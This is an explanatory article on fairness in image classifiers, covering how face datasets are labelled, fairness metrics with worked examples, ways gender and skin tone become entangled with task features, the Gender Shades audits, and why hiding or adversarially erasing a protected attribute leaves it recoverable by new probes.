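# Fairness in computer vision when protected and legitimate image attributes are entangled

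## How image classifiers represent people, and how fairness is measured

Fairness in computer vision is the study of whether programs that interpret images treat groups of people differently, and what designers can do about it. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label, such as "smiling" for a face or "malignant" for a skin lesion. The groups differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as gender, race, skin tone or age that should not improperly influence the decision. Many of the field's definitions come from work on lending and similar decisions, where each person is a row in a table and race or gender is a column. A photograph has no such column, and Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) observe in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* that the protected attribute is implicit in the pixels, mixed with whatever the classifier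 needs for its task.

### From a portrait to a decision

An image classifier receives a portrait as a grid of numbers. A portrait of 224 by 224 pixels, with one value each for red, green and blue at every pixel, has 150,528 numbers, each of which means little on its own. An encoder, which is a neural network with many layers, turns the grid into a far shorter list called an embedding (many papers say "representation"). ResNet-18, a common encoder, produces 512 numbers, each of which roughly measures how strongly some pattern is present in the image. The encoder learns these patterns during training, without anyone choosing them, and most of them have no name.

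The last step is simple by comparison. A linear layer multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂ + b

Here the z's are the entries of the embedding, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The classifier predicts the positive label if s is above zero and the negative label otherwise. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match the labels on a large set of example images. Plain training, technically called empirical risk minimization (ERM), aims for accuracy alone, with no fairness term.

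Designers often reuse an encoder trained for another task. In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday things, froze every layer except the last, and trained that layer to predict whether annotators had marked a celebrity's face as attractive. Its predictions matched the annotators' labels on 81% of young women's faces and 92% of older men's. Because the other layers were frozen, the predictions relied only on information in the 512 numbers that the encoder had already learned to produce from ImageNet.

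An embedding can also encode attributes that the network was not trained to predict. In *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) trained a network to distinguish about eight thousand people, without labels for gender, race or any other aspect of appearance. They then took individual units in the network's final layer, grouped face images by how strongly each unit responded, and averaged the faces in each group. As the response rose, the average face changed in gender for one unit and in race for another. Both traits help distinguish people, so the network learned them while being trained to recognize identity.

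### What the labels record

Fairness research requires two labels for every image. The target label, Y, is what the classifier should predict. The protected attribute, A, is the group someone assigned the image to, which may differ from the group the person belongs to. Many of these labels come from three face datasets, which were labeled in different ways.

CelebA, which Liu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, has 202,599 pictures of about ten thousand celebrities, each labelled with forty yes-or-no attributes. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists sixteen fairness studies that had used it by then. Liu and colleagues say only that "a professional labeling company" did the labelling. *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017) reports, from emails with Liu, that the annotators were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China,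 and that the work took three months. One attribute, "Male", records how a face looked to an annotator. Park and He stress that it does not establish biological sex or the person's own gender identity.

In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label the same 1,000 CelebA images. They disagreed on 3 images for eyeglasses, 23 for "male", 141 for "smiling" and 377 for "attractive". For high cheekbones they disagreed on 512, about what coin tosses would give. So labels for the protected attribute, "male", are fairly consistent in CelebA, but labels for some popular targets are not. A gain of a point or two in predicting "attractive" is small compared with the disagreement between the two annotators. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) lists "Male" as an objective attribute, alongside eyeglasses,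 but two annotators can agree that a face looks male and both be wrong about the person.

UTKFace has over 20,000 faces of people aged 0 to 116, with two gender codes and five race codes (White, Black, Asian, Indian and Others). According to AICIP, the research group behind it, an algorithm called DEX estimated age, gender and race, and one human annotator checked the results. ETH Zurich's *IMDB-WIKI* page describes DEX as a set of neural networks that estimate apparent age. Some of the labels that fairness researchers treat as ground truth are therefore a model's estimates that the annotator left unchanged. Researchers often then simplify the labels. *Configurable Fairness* (2024), following earlier papers, reduces race to White or not and age to under 35 or not.

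FairFace, a set of 108,501 images drawn mainly from Flickr, has the most careful labeling procedure of the three. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) sought a balance among seven race groups and paid three crowd workers to judge each face for race, gender and age group. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, three new workers judged the image, and if those workers could not agree either, the researchers discarded it. The researchers then trained a model on the results and rechecked by hand every image where its prediction differed from the label. This removes a lot of noise, but the labels are still judgments about appearance. They also rest on a contestable scheme, which treats Latino as a race that one can read from a face.

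Some later work changes the question annotators are asked. For FACET, a test set of 32,000 images, Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) asked for "perceived gender presentation", with an option outside the binary, because they argued that nobody can determine gender from a picture. They left out race and recorded skin tone as a spread of three annotators' answers on a ten-step scale. CelebA, UTKFace and FairFace all limit gender to two values, and statements about "women" and "men" in experiments on these datasets refer to perceived categories.

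### Five measures and one example

Take 1,000 women and 1,000 men. Among the women 700 have the positive target label, among the men 300. The base-rate gap is the difference between those two shares:

base-rate gap = P(Y = 1 | woman) − P(Y = 1 | man) = 0.70 − 0.30 = 40 percentage points

The vertical bar means "among", so the first term is the share of positives among women. The figures are round but realistic. *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022) reports that in CelebA's training set, 67.91% of the images of women are labeled "attractive", compared with 27.93% of the images of men.

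The base-rate gap belongs to the data and exists before anyone trains a classifier. The remaining measures compare a classifier's prediction, written Ŷ, with the labels or across the groups. The demographic parity gap is the same subtraction with predictions in place of labels:

demographic parity gap = | P(Ŷ = 1 | woman) − P(Ŷ = 1 | man) |

Demographic parity holds when the classifier gives the positive label equally often to both groups, whatever their true labels. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) made two objections to it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. First, a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. Second, even a perfectly accurate predictor violates it when the groups' base rates differ.

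Their alternative compares like with like. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly positive people whom the classifier marks positive; the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative people whom it marks positive by mistake. Equalized odds holds when women and men have the same TPR and the same FPR. Equal opportunity is a looser condition that concerns the TPR alone. *README* (2020), a paper on fair face representations, turns them into numbers like this:

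equal opportunity gap = | TPR(women) − TPR(men) |

equalized odds gap = ½ ( | TPR(women) − TPR(men) | + | FPR(women) − FPR(men) | )

(*README* writes the second term with true negative rates, which is equivalent.) Other papers take the larger of the two differences, or their sum, so readers need to check the formula before comparing figures across papers.

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's lowest accuracy across the subsets of test images defined by both label and group, which here are positive women, negative women, positive men, and negative men.

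The table applies these measures to three classifiers. The first is perfect. The second finds 630 of the 700 positive women and 240 of the 300 positive men, but wrongly marks 60 negative women and 70 negative men as positive. The third gives everyone the positive label without using the image.

| | Perfect | Ordinary | Always positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 100% | 87% | 50% |
| Demographic parity gap | 40 points | 38 points | 0 |
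| Equal opportunity gap | 0 | 10 points | 0 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0 | 10 points | 0 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 100% | 80% | 0% |

The perfect classifier meets equalized odds exactly but has a demographic parity gap of 40 points, because a classifier that is always right reproduces the base-rate gap. *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (2022) prefers equalized odds because, when base rates differ, a classifier has to misclassify some people deliberately to reach parity. In the last column, a useless classifier scores zero on every gap, so a fairness gap means little without an accuracy figure.

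Average accuracy can mislead too. A standard test, dating from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), uses CelebA to predict blond hair. Blond men are the rarest group, with 1,387 of about 162,000 training images (0.85%) by the count in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). A classifier could get all of them wrong and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy on data with that mix. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), plain training scored over 90% on average but 45% on blond men. Recent work such as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still reports both figures.

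All these measures are computed from only three columns, Y, A and Ŷ, without the images or the features behind a prediction. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious, and they prove that two situations can produce identical columns even though they have different causes and seem to call for different verdicts. "Perfect" in the table means only that the predictions match the labels. A classifier that reproduced every "attractive" label in CelebA would have an equalized odds gap of zero, but it would also reproduce the annotators' tastes. Whether anyone should close the 40-point gap therefore depends on its cause, which the three columns are not enough to determine.

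### Independence and mutual information

Both main criteria require statistical independence, which means that knowing one quantity doesn't change the probability of the other. Demographic parity requires the prediction to be independent of the protected attribute. Equalized odds requires this independence within each value of the true label, so knowing someone's gender doesn't help predict the classifier's output once the true label is known.

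Zero correlation does not establish independence, though people sometimes equate the two. Correlation measures only how well a straight line describes a relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1. In CelebA, the correlation between "Wearing Lipstick" and "Male" is −0.789, by Park and He's calculation, which rules out independence. But suppose one number in an embedding is 0 for every woman, −1 for half of the men and +1 for the other half. The average is 0 in both groups, so the best-fitting line is flat and the correlation with gender is zero, but the number's absolute value still reveals gender in every case. Independence would require the whole distribution of values to match between the groups, including its spread and shape. This difference matters for embeddings, but for two yes-or-no quantities, such as a binary prediction and a binary attribute, zero correlation does imply independence.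 Dehdashtian and colleagues sort methods for fair representations by whether they remove only linear dependence, equalize only the averages, or aim to remove all statistical dependence.

Mutual information measures full dependence with a single number. For an embedding Z and an attribute A it is

I(Z; A) = Σ p(z, a) log₂ [ p(z, a) / ( p(z) p(a) ) ]

The fraction compares how often a value z and a group a occur together with how often they would if they were independent, and the sum averages the logarithm of that ratio over all combinations. For continuous values, an integral replaces the sum. The result is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. It is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent. In the lopsided embedding above, it is one bit, because gender can be determined exactly from the number.

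The running example falls between these extremes. Of the 2,000 people, 35% are positive women, 35% are negative men, 15% are positive men, and 15% are negative women. If label and gender were independent, each group would make up 25%. With the label Y in place of Z, the formula gives 0.7 × log₂(0.35/0.25) + 0.3 × log₂(0.15/0.25), or about 0.12 bits. Someone who knows only a person's label can guess their gender correctly 70% of the time, compared with 50% without the label.

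A prediction that the linear layer computes from the embedding alone cannot contain more information about gender than the embedding does. If the embedding is fully independent of gender, then every classifier built on it satisfies demographic parity, which is a major advantage of working on the embedding instead of on each classifier separately. However, a perfect classifier's predictions equal the labels and so carry 0.12 bits of information about gender, which means its embedding must carry at least that much. Reducing the embedding's information about gender below that level means giving up some accuracy.

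## What it means for a protected attribute to be entangled with task signal

The 0.12 bits of information about gender in the running example come from a correlation between the labels. Researchers call this entanglement, but they also use the word for three other conditions: a visible trait that informs both labels, a camera image that mixes skin tone with lighting, and a network that stores two attributes in overlapping directions. All four make it hard to remove protected information without losing task information, but a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

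### Correlated labels

Label correlation means that A and Y occur together in a dataset more or less often than expected by chance. It depends only on the labels, not the images, so anyone can test for it by checking whether the base-rate gap is zero.

Resampling can remove the correlation between gender and label. In the running example, randomly dropping 400 of the 700 positive women and 400 of the 700 negative men leaves 300 people in each combination of gender and label, so the base-rate gap and the mutual information are both zero. This discards 800 of the 2,000 images. Giving the rarer groups more weight in training balances the statistics in the same way without discarding any images.

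Dehdashtian and colleagues call the correlation between a protected attribute and a task label spurious if the two are independent in the world and correlated only in the dataset. If the two are also dependent in the world, they call the dependence intrinsic. Researchers have created spurious correlations on purpose, for instance by converting some of the images in a standard set of small photographs to greyscale and treating color as the protected attribute. Age and grey hair, by contrast, are dependent in any representative sample of people. A designer can balance a dataset to remove that dependence, but it will still be present in the population on which the classifier is used. Dehdashtian and colleagues expect a necessary trade-off between performance and fairness only when the dependence is intrinsic.

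Under-representation is a different problem, and either can occur without the other. In a dataset of 1,000 women and 50 men where half of each group is positive, gender and label are uncorrelated, but a classifier has very few examples of men to learn from. The running example has equal numbers of women and men but a 40-point gap.

Bias amplification occurs when a trained model's predictions differ more between groups than its training labels do. If a classifier trained on the running example gave the positive label to 80% of women and 20% of men, its gap would be 60 points, 20 more than in the training labels. A classifier with a gap of exactly 40 points would reproduce the labels' gap without amplifying it.

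### Traits that inform both labels

A shared feature is something visible that helps predict both the protected attribute and the target. Jang and Wang's *FADES* gives two examples from portraits. Baldness helps predict both gender and hair color labels, since a bald head has no hair color to label. A moustache helps predict gender and, in CelebA, whether annotators marked a face as "attractive".

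A trait entangles gender with the label if it still predicts both after resampling has balanced the labels. Of the 1,200 people left, half are men, and half of each gender have the positive label. Suppose 120 of the men have moustaches, and 30 of those 120 have the positive label. Gender and label are independent, but a moustache still identifies a man with certainty and lowers the chance of a positive label from 50% to 25%. Any classifier that uses moustaches to predict the label also picks up information about gender.

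Changing the dataset cannot fully remove this entanglement. A designer could select images so that moustaches no longer predict the label "attractive", because that correlation comes from the annotators' taste. But no selection of real portraits will make moustaches as common among women as among men, and no relabeling will give a bald head a hair color. The designer still has to decide whether the classifier may use the trait.

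Face editing has the same problem. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) compares methods for altering CelebA faces to change a classifier's answer. A baseline method succeeded about 75% of the time, but it added facial hair to women's faces and left visible artifacts. The paper's own method suppressed such edits and kept the original features. When it edited the "male" attribute, it removed makeup but kept the person's hair length, because CelebA contains men with long hair. Makeup is therefore more closely associated with gender than hair length is in that dataset.

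A proxy is a feature that a model uses as a stand-in for the protected attribute. Zip code can stand in for race in credit scoring, and ties and dresses can stand in for gender in photographs. A tie has no bearing on whether its wearer is smiling, so a smile classifier that relied on ties would be using gender to predict smiling. A shared feature is present in the images regardless of how a classifier uses it. Baldness is one example, because it is correlated with gender but a hair-color classifier also has to detect it to label images correctly.

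### Skin tone, light and exposure

The brightness of a pixel is roughly the share of light that a surface reflects, multiplied by the light falling on it. Feng, Bolkart and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation*, use this equation for faces. Suppose one person's skin reflects 60% of the light and another's reflects 30%, and photograph both under a lamp of strength 100 and a lamp of strength 200:

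| | Dim light (100) | Bright light (200) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lighter skin (reflects 60%) | 60 | 120 |
| Darker skin (reflects 30%) | 30 | 60 |

Lighter skin in dim light and darker skin in bright light both produce a pixel value of 60. Exposure is a third factor, since doubling the camera's exposure also turns the 30 in the bottom row into 60. No algorithm can recover the skin tone from that number alone, because doubling the light and halving the reflectance always gives the same pixel value. This is true even if the dataset is perfectly balanced, and with or without labels.

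People struggle with the ambiguity too. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) note in *Skin Tone in the Wild* that someone with the darkest tone on a ten-step scale can look like step 3 under intense light. Their annotators followed a ten-page protocol and saw several pictures of each person when available, but they chose the same step only 38.8% of the time, though they were within one step of each other 88% of the time.

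Errors from lighting vary with skin tone. *True to Tone?* (2026) measured how well software that turns photographs into virtual humans preserves skin tone under three lighting setups. For the two lightest classes, the error barely changed. For the darkest class, the median error rose from 11.37 under the most favorable lighting to 53.85 under the least favorable. Lighting also affects skin tone measurements in medical images. Using synthetic images, *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) found that pigment alone explained 39% to 50% of the variation in measured tone, while pigment and lighting together explained about 70%.

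Better imaging can help, and so can more context. If two faces in one photograph share the same light and have brightness 60 and 120, the second person's skin must reflect twice as much of it, however bright the lamp is. Feng and colleagues used this idea in a network that estimates the light from the whole scene and assumes it is the same for every face. They tested the network on 2,163 rendered faces with known skin color, measuring error as an angle computed from lightness and yellowness. For the darkest skin type, it was off by 18 degrees on average, while five of six earlier methods were off by 47 to 84. The sixth did well on dark skin but was off by 95 degrees on the lightest type. Scene context was only part of the solution, because the same network was off by 46 degrees on the darkest type when combined with a standard face model derived from 200 white people. The large improvement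 on that type came from replacing the standard model with one based on a balanced range of skin tones.

Controlling brightness also narrows some gaps that look demographic. Face recognition software scores how similar two pictures are. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores that African American and Caucasian women received for pairs of pictures of the same person. Balancing facial brightness between the groups reduced the separation between their scores by up to 57.6%.

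### Overlapping directions in a model

A network can entangle attributes that vary separately in the world. Many women have short hair and many men have long hair, but in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) found hair length and gender entangled in StyleGAN2, a network that generates a face from a list of numbers. For each attribute, they trained a linear model on those numbers to find the direction along which the attribute changes most. Moving along the hair direction to shorten a face's hair also made the face more masculine. The skin color direction showed no comparable problem.

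A two-number example shows why. Let the gender direction be g = (1, 0) and the hair direction h = (0.6, 0.8). One step along h changes the gender score by

g · h = 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6

Subtracting the overlap gives a new direction, h − 0.6g = (0, 0.8). Moving by this vector changes the hair score by 0.64 and leaves the gender score unchanged. Balakrishnan and colleagues made the same correction for all their attributes at once, and in their example images the change in apparent gender disappeared.

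Better training or a later correction of this sort can in principle undo this kind of mixing, because the overlap is in the network and not in faces. In practice, the conditions reinforce one another. If most long-haired men in the training photographs have beards, training does little to make the network represent hair length and beards separately. Even after the correction, the generator often added a beard when the researchers lengthened a man's hair, and they suspect the training photographs as one possible cause.

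### Gender Shades and its error gaps

The best-known dispute over which of these conditions applies concerns software that guesses gender from a face. Gender is the target label, and skin type is the protected attribute.

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which the researchers split into lighter (I to III) and darker (IV to VI). Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set, compared with 4.4% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark. In April and May 2017 the researchers ran three commercial classifiers on the portraits and found these error rates:

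| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Skin type alone does not account for this pattern, since Face++ did about equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men. Photo quality could also have contributed, because the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were consistent and skin types varied most. Error rates for darker-skinned women there were still 23.8% to 36.0%, while no other group's exceeded 5.7%. The comparison with lighter-skinned women is weak, because South Africa contributed only about 27 of them. The researchers also warned that darker skin might not be fully responsible for the errors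 and might be correlated with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, which none of the companies had disclosed.

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, took up that question at IBM, one of the three companies. They rebuilt the set of portraits (1,204 images) and ran IBM's August 2018 classifier on it. It classified gender correctly for 82.5% of dark-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group. They then changed only the skin in the photographs. Light and dark skin in these portraits differed almost entirely in brightness rather than hue, so they altered only the brightness of skin pixels. One method added a constant to every skin pixel. A slower and more realistic method reshaped the distribution of brightness values to match another skin type.

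Among 212 dark-skinned women, lightening the skin corrected the classifier's errors on 5 with the first method and 9 with the second. Among 296 light-skinned women, darkening the skin caused no new errors with the first method and 2 with the second. The researchers concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. That is fair as an average, but the classifier had originally been wrong about roughly 37 of the dark-skinned women, so the second method corrected about a quarter of its errors on them. Because changing the brightness of skin resembles changing the light on it, the result is also evidence against lighting as the main cause.

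Hair was the next candidate. The researchers had noticed that most of the misclassified women had short hair, and the classifier's accuracy split accordingly:

| | Short hair | Long hair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dark-skinned women | 75% | 92% |
| Light-skinned women | 90% | 99.5% |

In these portraits, 72% of dark-skinned women had short hair, compared with 46% of light-skinned women. Dark-skinned women average about 80% in this table and light-skinned women 95%. Dark-skinned women would average about 84% if they had the same mix of hair lengths as light-skinned women. (These averages do not quite match the paper's overall figures.) The correlation between skin tone and hair length in the test set therefore explains less than a third of the gap, and a 15-point difference remains among women with short hair.

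Muthukumar and colleagues also trained new classifiers on faces cropped to exclude hair, and the gap persisted. With features from IBM's software, accuracy was 66.3% for dark-skinned women and 80.6% for light-skinned women. They concluded that hair length was not the driver either. The result shows that a gap can arise without hair, but not how far the original classifier relied on hair, since the new ones never saw it. Their remaining explanation was the face itself. When they searched for the smallest parts of an image that were enough for a "female" answer, lips, eyes and cheeks stood out, often with makeup. Makeup would be the same kind of shared feature as baldness, though the researchers did not test its effect by altering it.

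Balakrishnan and colleagues changed one attribute at a time on generated faces. They made 1,000 sets of eight images, each showing one starting face in every combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated every image for each attribute, and the researchers used those ratings as ground truth rather than the attributes the generator was meant to produce. After they removed faces that looked fake, ambiguous or too young, 5,335 remained. They tested two classifiers of their own, one trained on CelebA and one on FairFace. Both did markedly worse on dark-skinned women in a replica of the parliamentary set.

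That pattern disappeared on the generated faces. A regression of the classifiers' errors on all the rated attributes found significant effects for facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age, and a negligible one for skin color. The classifiers made more errors on women when their hair was shorter. The researchers think the classifiers judge gender partly by hair length, and that this looks like skin-color bias when the dark-skinned women in a test set have shorter hair. The parliamentary results suggest adding dark-skinned women to the training data, but the results on generated faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

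The generator's unintended changes weaken the result. It tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, and nobody had rated the images for earrings. The earrings could have made the classifiers more accurate on dark-skinned women, the group on which *Gender Shades* found them failing. The added beards probably explain why longer hair did not raise the error rate for men.

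A recent experiment gives another reason to be cautious about generated faces. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened skin in 54 generated images and 210 real photographs, then scored them with programs that rate image quality. One widely used program gave clearly higher scores to darker skin on the generated faces. On the real faces, the difference reversed and was 6.5 times smaller. Mostly, the program scored real photographs lower whether the skin was lightened or darkened, and changing the rest of the picture by the same amount lowered the score about as much. These programs do not classify gender, so Xu's result does not overturn either earlier experiment, but both of those depend on altered or generated images. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) uses a newer design,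 editing only the face in real photographs and leaving clothing, pose and background unchanged. This rules out many other explanations, but the edits change skin tone and facial features together, so the design cannot separate their effects.

Newer audits still find large gaps and suggest that traits other than skin and hair matter. *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) tested gender classifiers on 13,200 generated faces and found more errors on those meant to look less attractive, especially for non-White women. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), which used faces from two image generators, InsightFace and DeepFace identified Black women's gender correctly between 32.5% and 58.5% of the time, while FairFace was correct at least 95.5% of the time for women of every race tested. More varied training data may explain the difference, whichever trait is the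 cause. But a classifier that Balakrishnan and colleagues trained on the FairFace dataset still had the gap on real parliamentary portraits, so balancing a dataset by race and gender does not guarantee that the gap will disappear.

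## Why hiding or adversarially erasing the attribute falls short

Balancing a dataset by race or gender leaves both visible in every picture. Many researchers have therefore tried to hide the protected attribute from the classifier, an approach known as fairness through blindness. The argument for it has three premises:

- A classifier that has no information about gender cannot use gender.
- Designers can remove the information about gender from an image or its embedding.
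- A classifier that does not use gender treats women and men fairly.

A classifier cannot use gender if the information it receives is statistically independent of gender. Withholding the gender label or covering the face removes much less information than that. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bank that ignores applicants' gender but reads their employment history. An applicant who has worked as a nurse is probably a woman, and the bank needs the employment history to judge the loan. So the case for hiding gender depends on how completely designers can remove the information, and on whether complete removal would be fair.

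### Covering the person

In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested how much of a photograph must be removed before a model can no longer predict gender. They used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions and labels for 80 kinds of object, and OpenImages, a similar collection with 599 kinds. They inferred perceived gender from caption words in COCO and took it from annotators' judgments in OpenImages. In most conditions, they altered every image in the same way, then trained and tested a ResNet-50 on the altered images.

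The scores below are AUCs (areas under the curve). The AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a higher "female" score to a random image labeled female than to a random image labeled male. Guessing gives 50%.

| What remained of the image | COCO | OpenImages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 93.4% | 81.2% |
| Person on a black background | 92.7% | – |
| Background, with the person's silhouette blacked out | 79.6% | – |
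| White silhouette on black | 74.8% | – |
| Background, with a black rectangle over the person | 70.8% | 63.1% |
| White rectangle on black | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| 7 by 7 pixels, in color | 59.2% | 63.9% |
| Average red, green and blue values only | 58.0% | 59.1% |

Even the white rectangle helps predict gender, because in COCO's training set women fill 18% of the image on average and men 13%. The poses the classifier scored as most male were small and active, while those it scored as most female were larger and standing still. The researchers similarly attribute the average-color result to the many pictures of men that show grassy sports fields and the many pictures of women that are close-ups, generally of people with lighter skin. COCO images of 28 by 28 pixels gave an AUC of 61.9% in color but only 51.9% without it.

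Objects in an image also help predict gender. A simple model given only a list of the labeled objects in each COCO image scored 75.4%. Skateboards and ties were associated with men, and handbags and hair driers with women. With only ten randomly chosen object types, the model still scored 58.0%. Such cues also carry over to another dataset, since a classifier trained on COCO images with rectangles covering the people scored 60.7% on OpenImages.

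An AUC of 58% is weak evidence about any one person's gender, so heavy covering does remove most of the gender information. But an image reduced to its average color no longer shows objects such as a skateboard. Meister and colleagues caution that a gender cue in a dataset does not necessarily cause harm, and that a classifier trained for another task might not use it.

### Balancing the labels and measuring leakage

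In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) measured how well a second classifier, called a probe (or an attacker), could predict gender from the first classifier's output instead of its input. Protected information that a probe can recover is called leakage.

A probe that received only COCO's true object labels predicted gender correctly 67.7% of the time, on test data with equal numbers of women and men. A probe that received a ResNet-50's scores for the same objects was correct 70.5% of the time. Comparing these two figures directly would understate the problem, because the ResNet-50 made many mistakes, and random mistakes blur the information about gender. The researchers therefore flipped true labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the predictions, as measured by F1, a score that penalizes both missed objects and false alarms. The probe's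 accuracy on these degraded labels fell to 60.5%. They define amplification as the remaining excess:

amplification = 70.46 − 60.53 = 9.93 percentage points

This differs from comparing the gap in predictions with the gap in labels, because the probe can combine all 80 objects. The researchers then discarded images until each object appeared about equally often with women and with men, and did the same for imSitu, a dataset of activities such as cooking.

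| | Probe on degraded labels | Probe on predictions | Amplification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO, original | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

Balancing made the labels nearly uninformative about gender, but the predictions still correlated with it. The researchers explain that features can't be balanced without labels. Suppose a dataset has equally many pictures of women and men cooking, but the cooking pictures often include unlabeled children. A classifier may then associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women across the dataset, it will predict "cooking" too often for women.

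One probe received the model's raw scores and the other only yes-or-no labels. Raw scores can hold more information, so this difference may account for part of the amplification. But it would inflate the amplification figures for the original and balanced data alike, so it does not explain why balancing failed to reduce them. Balancing did lower total leakage, by about seven points on COCO but only two on imSitu.

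### Training against an adversary

If the cues are too numerous to list, a designer can try to make the network find and discard them. Adversarial training attempts this. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, describe the usual arrangement, which is the same for text and images. A task classifier predicts the target label from the encoder's embedding, and an adversary predicts the protected attribute from the same embedding. Each round of training has four steps:

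1. The encoder computes the embeddings, and the task classifier and the adversary make their predictions.
2. Training adjusts the adversary to reduce its loss, L_adv, a number that grows with its errors.
3. Training adjusts the task classifier to reduce the task loss, L_task.
4. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce L_task and increase L_adv.

The fourth step relies on a reversed gradient. A gradient gives, for each weight in a network, how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training normally moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. A special layer between the encoder and the adversary passes the embedding forward unchanged, but on the way back it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ. The encoder's weights therefore move in the direction that makes the adversary worse. In effect, training minimizes this quantity for the encoder:

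L_task − λ L_adv

The weight λ sets the penalty for revealing the attribute. Training minimizes the task loss minus λ times the adversary's loss. Suppose an encoder could keep the information about gender, with a task loss of 0.4 and an adversary loss of 0.15, or discard it, with a task loss of 0.6 and an adversary loss of 1 (the loss in bits of a coin-flip guess). With λ = 1, the total is 0.25 for keeping the information and −0.40 for discarding it, so training favors discarding it. With λ = 0.2, the totals are 0.37 for keeping it and 0.40 for discarding it, so training favors keeping it.

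Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared adversarial training with covering people in the image. On COCO, blacking out faces lowered amplification only from 9.9 to 9.3 points. A black box over the whole person lowered it to 5.3, but F1 fell from 53.8 to 41.8. Adversarial training at the network's last convolutional layer worked better, lowering amplification to 4.6 points and F1 only to 52.5. But a probe could still predict gender from the model's predictions 64.9% of the time.

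Another version of the method removes pixels from the image, so researchers can inspect what it removed. When Meister and colleagues repeated it, 76.8% of the removed pixels were in the background and 23.2% were on people. Background makes up most of a typical COCO image, so this split does not show that the method targeted the background. But the method did remove about a fifth of all background pixels, which an object classifier may need.

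### What a fresh probe finds

Embeddings can still contain the protected attribute after the adversary's accuracy falls to chance. The encoder and the adversary change together during training, so the encoder may only have moved the information into a form that this adversary cannot yet detect. The proper test is to freeze the encoder, discard the adversary and train a new probe on the finished embeddings.

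Elazar and Goldberg tested adversarial removal on tweets, training a model to predict sentiment while hiding the writer's race, which an earlier algorithm had inferred from wording and location. The adversary's accuracy at predicting race fell to 49.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a new probe with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same data, reached 56.0%, and it reached 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. The figure was 64.5% without adversarial training, so the method removed only some of the information. Raising λ, the weight given to the adversary, did not help, because values above 5 made training on the sentiment task so unstable that its accuracy never rose above 50%.

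Adversarial training can also leave an attribute recoverable from image features. Wang, Qinami and colleagues trained a network to recognize objects while hiding whether each picture was in color or greyscale. A linear probe distinguished the two with 99.0% accuracy before adversarial training and 78.2% afterwards. The researchers cite the drop as confirmation that the training worked, but 78.2% is still far above chance. The problem persists in more recent work. *PASS* (2025), a paper on privacy, found that adversarial methods protected against the adversary used in training but remained vulnerable to newly trained ones. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), a simple linear probe still recovered considerable information after gradient reversal.

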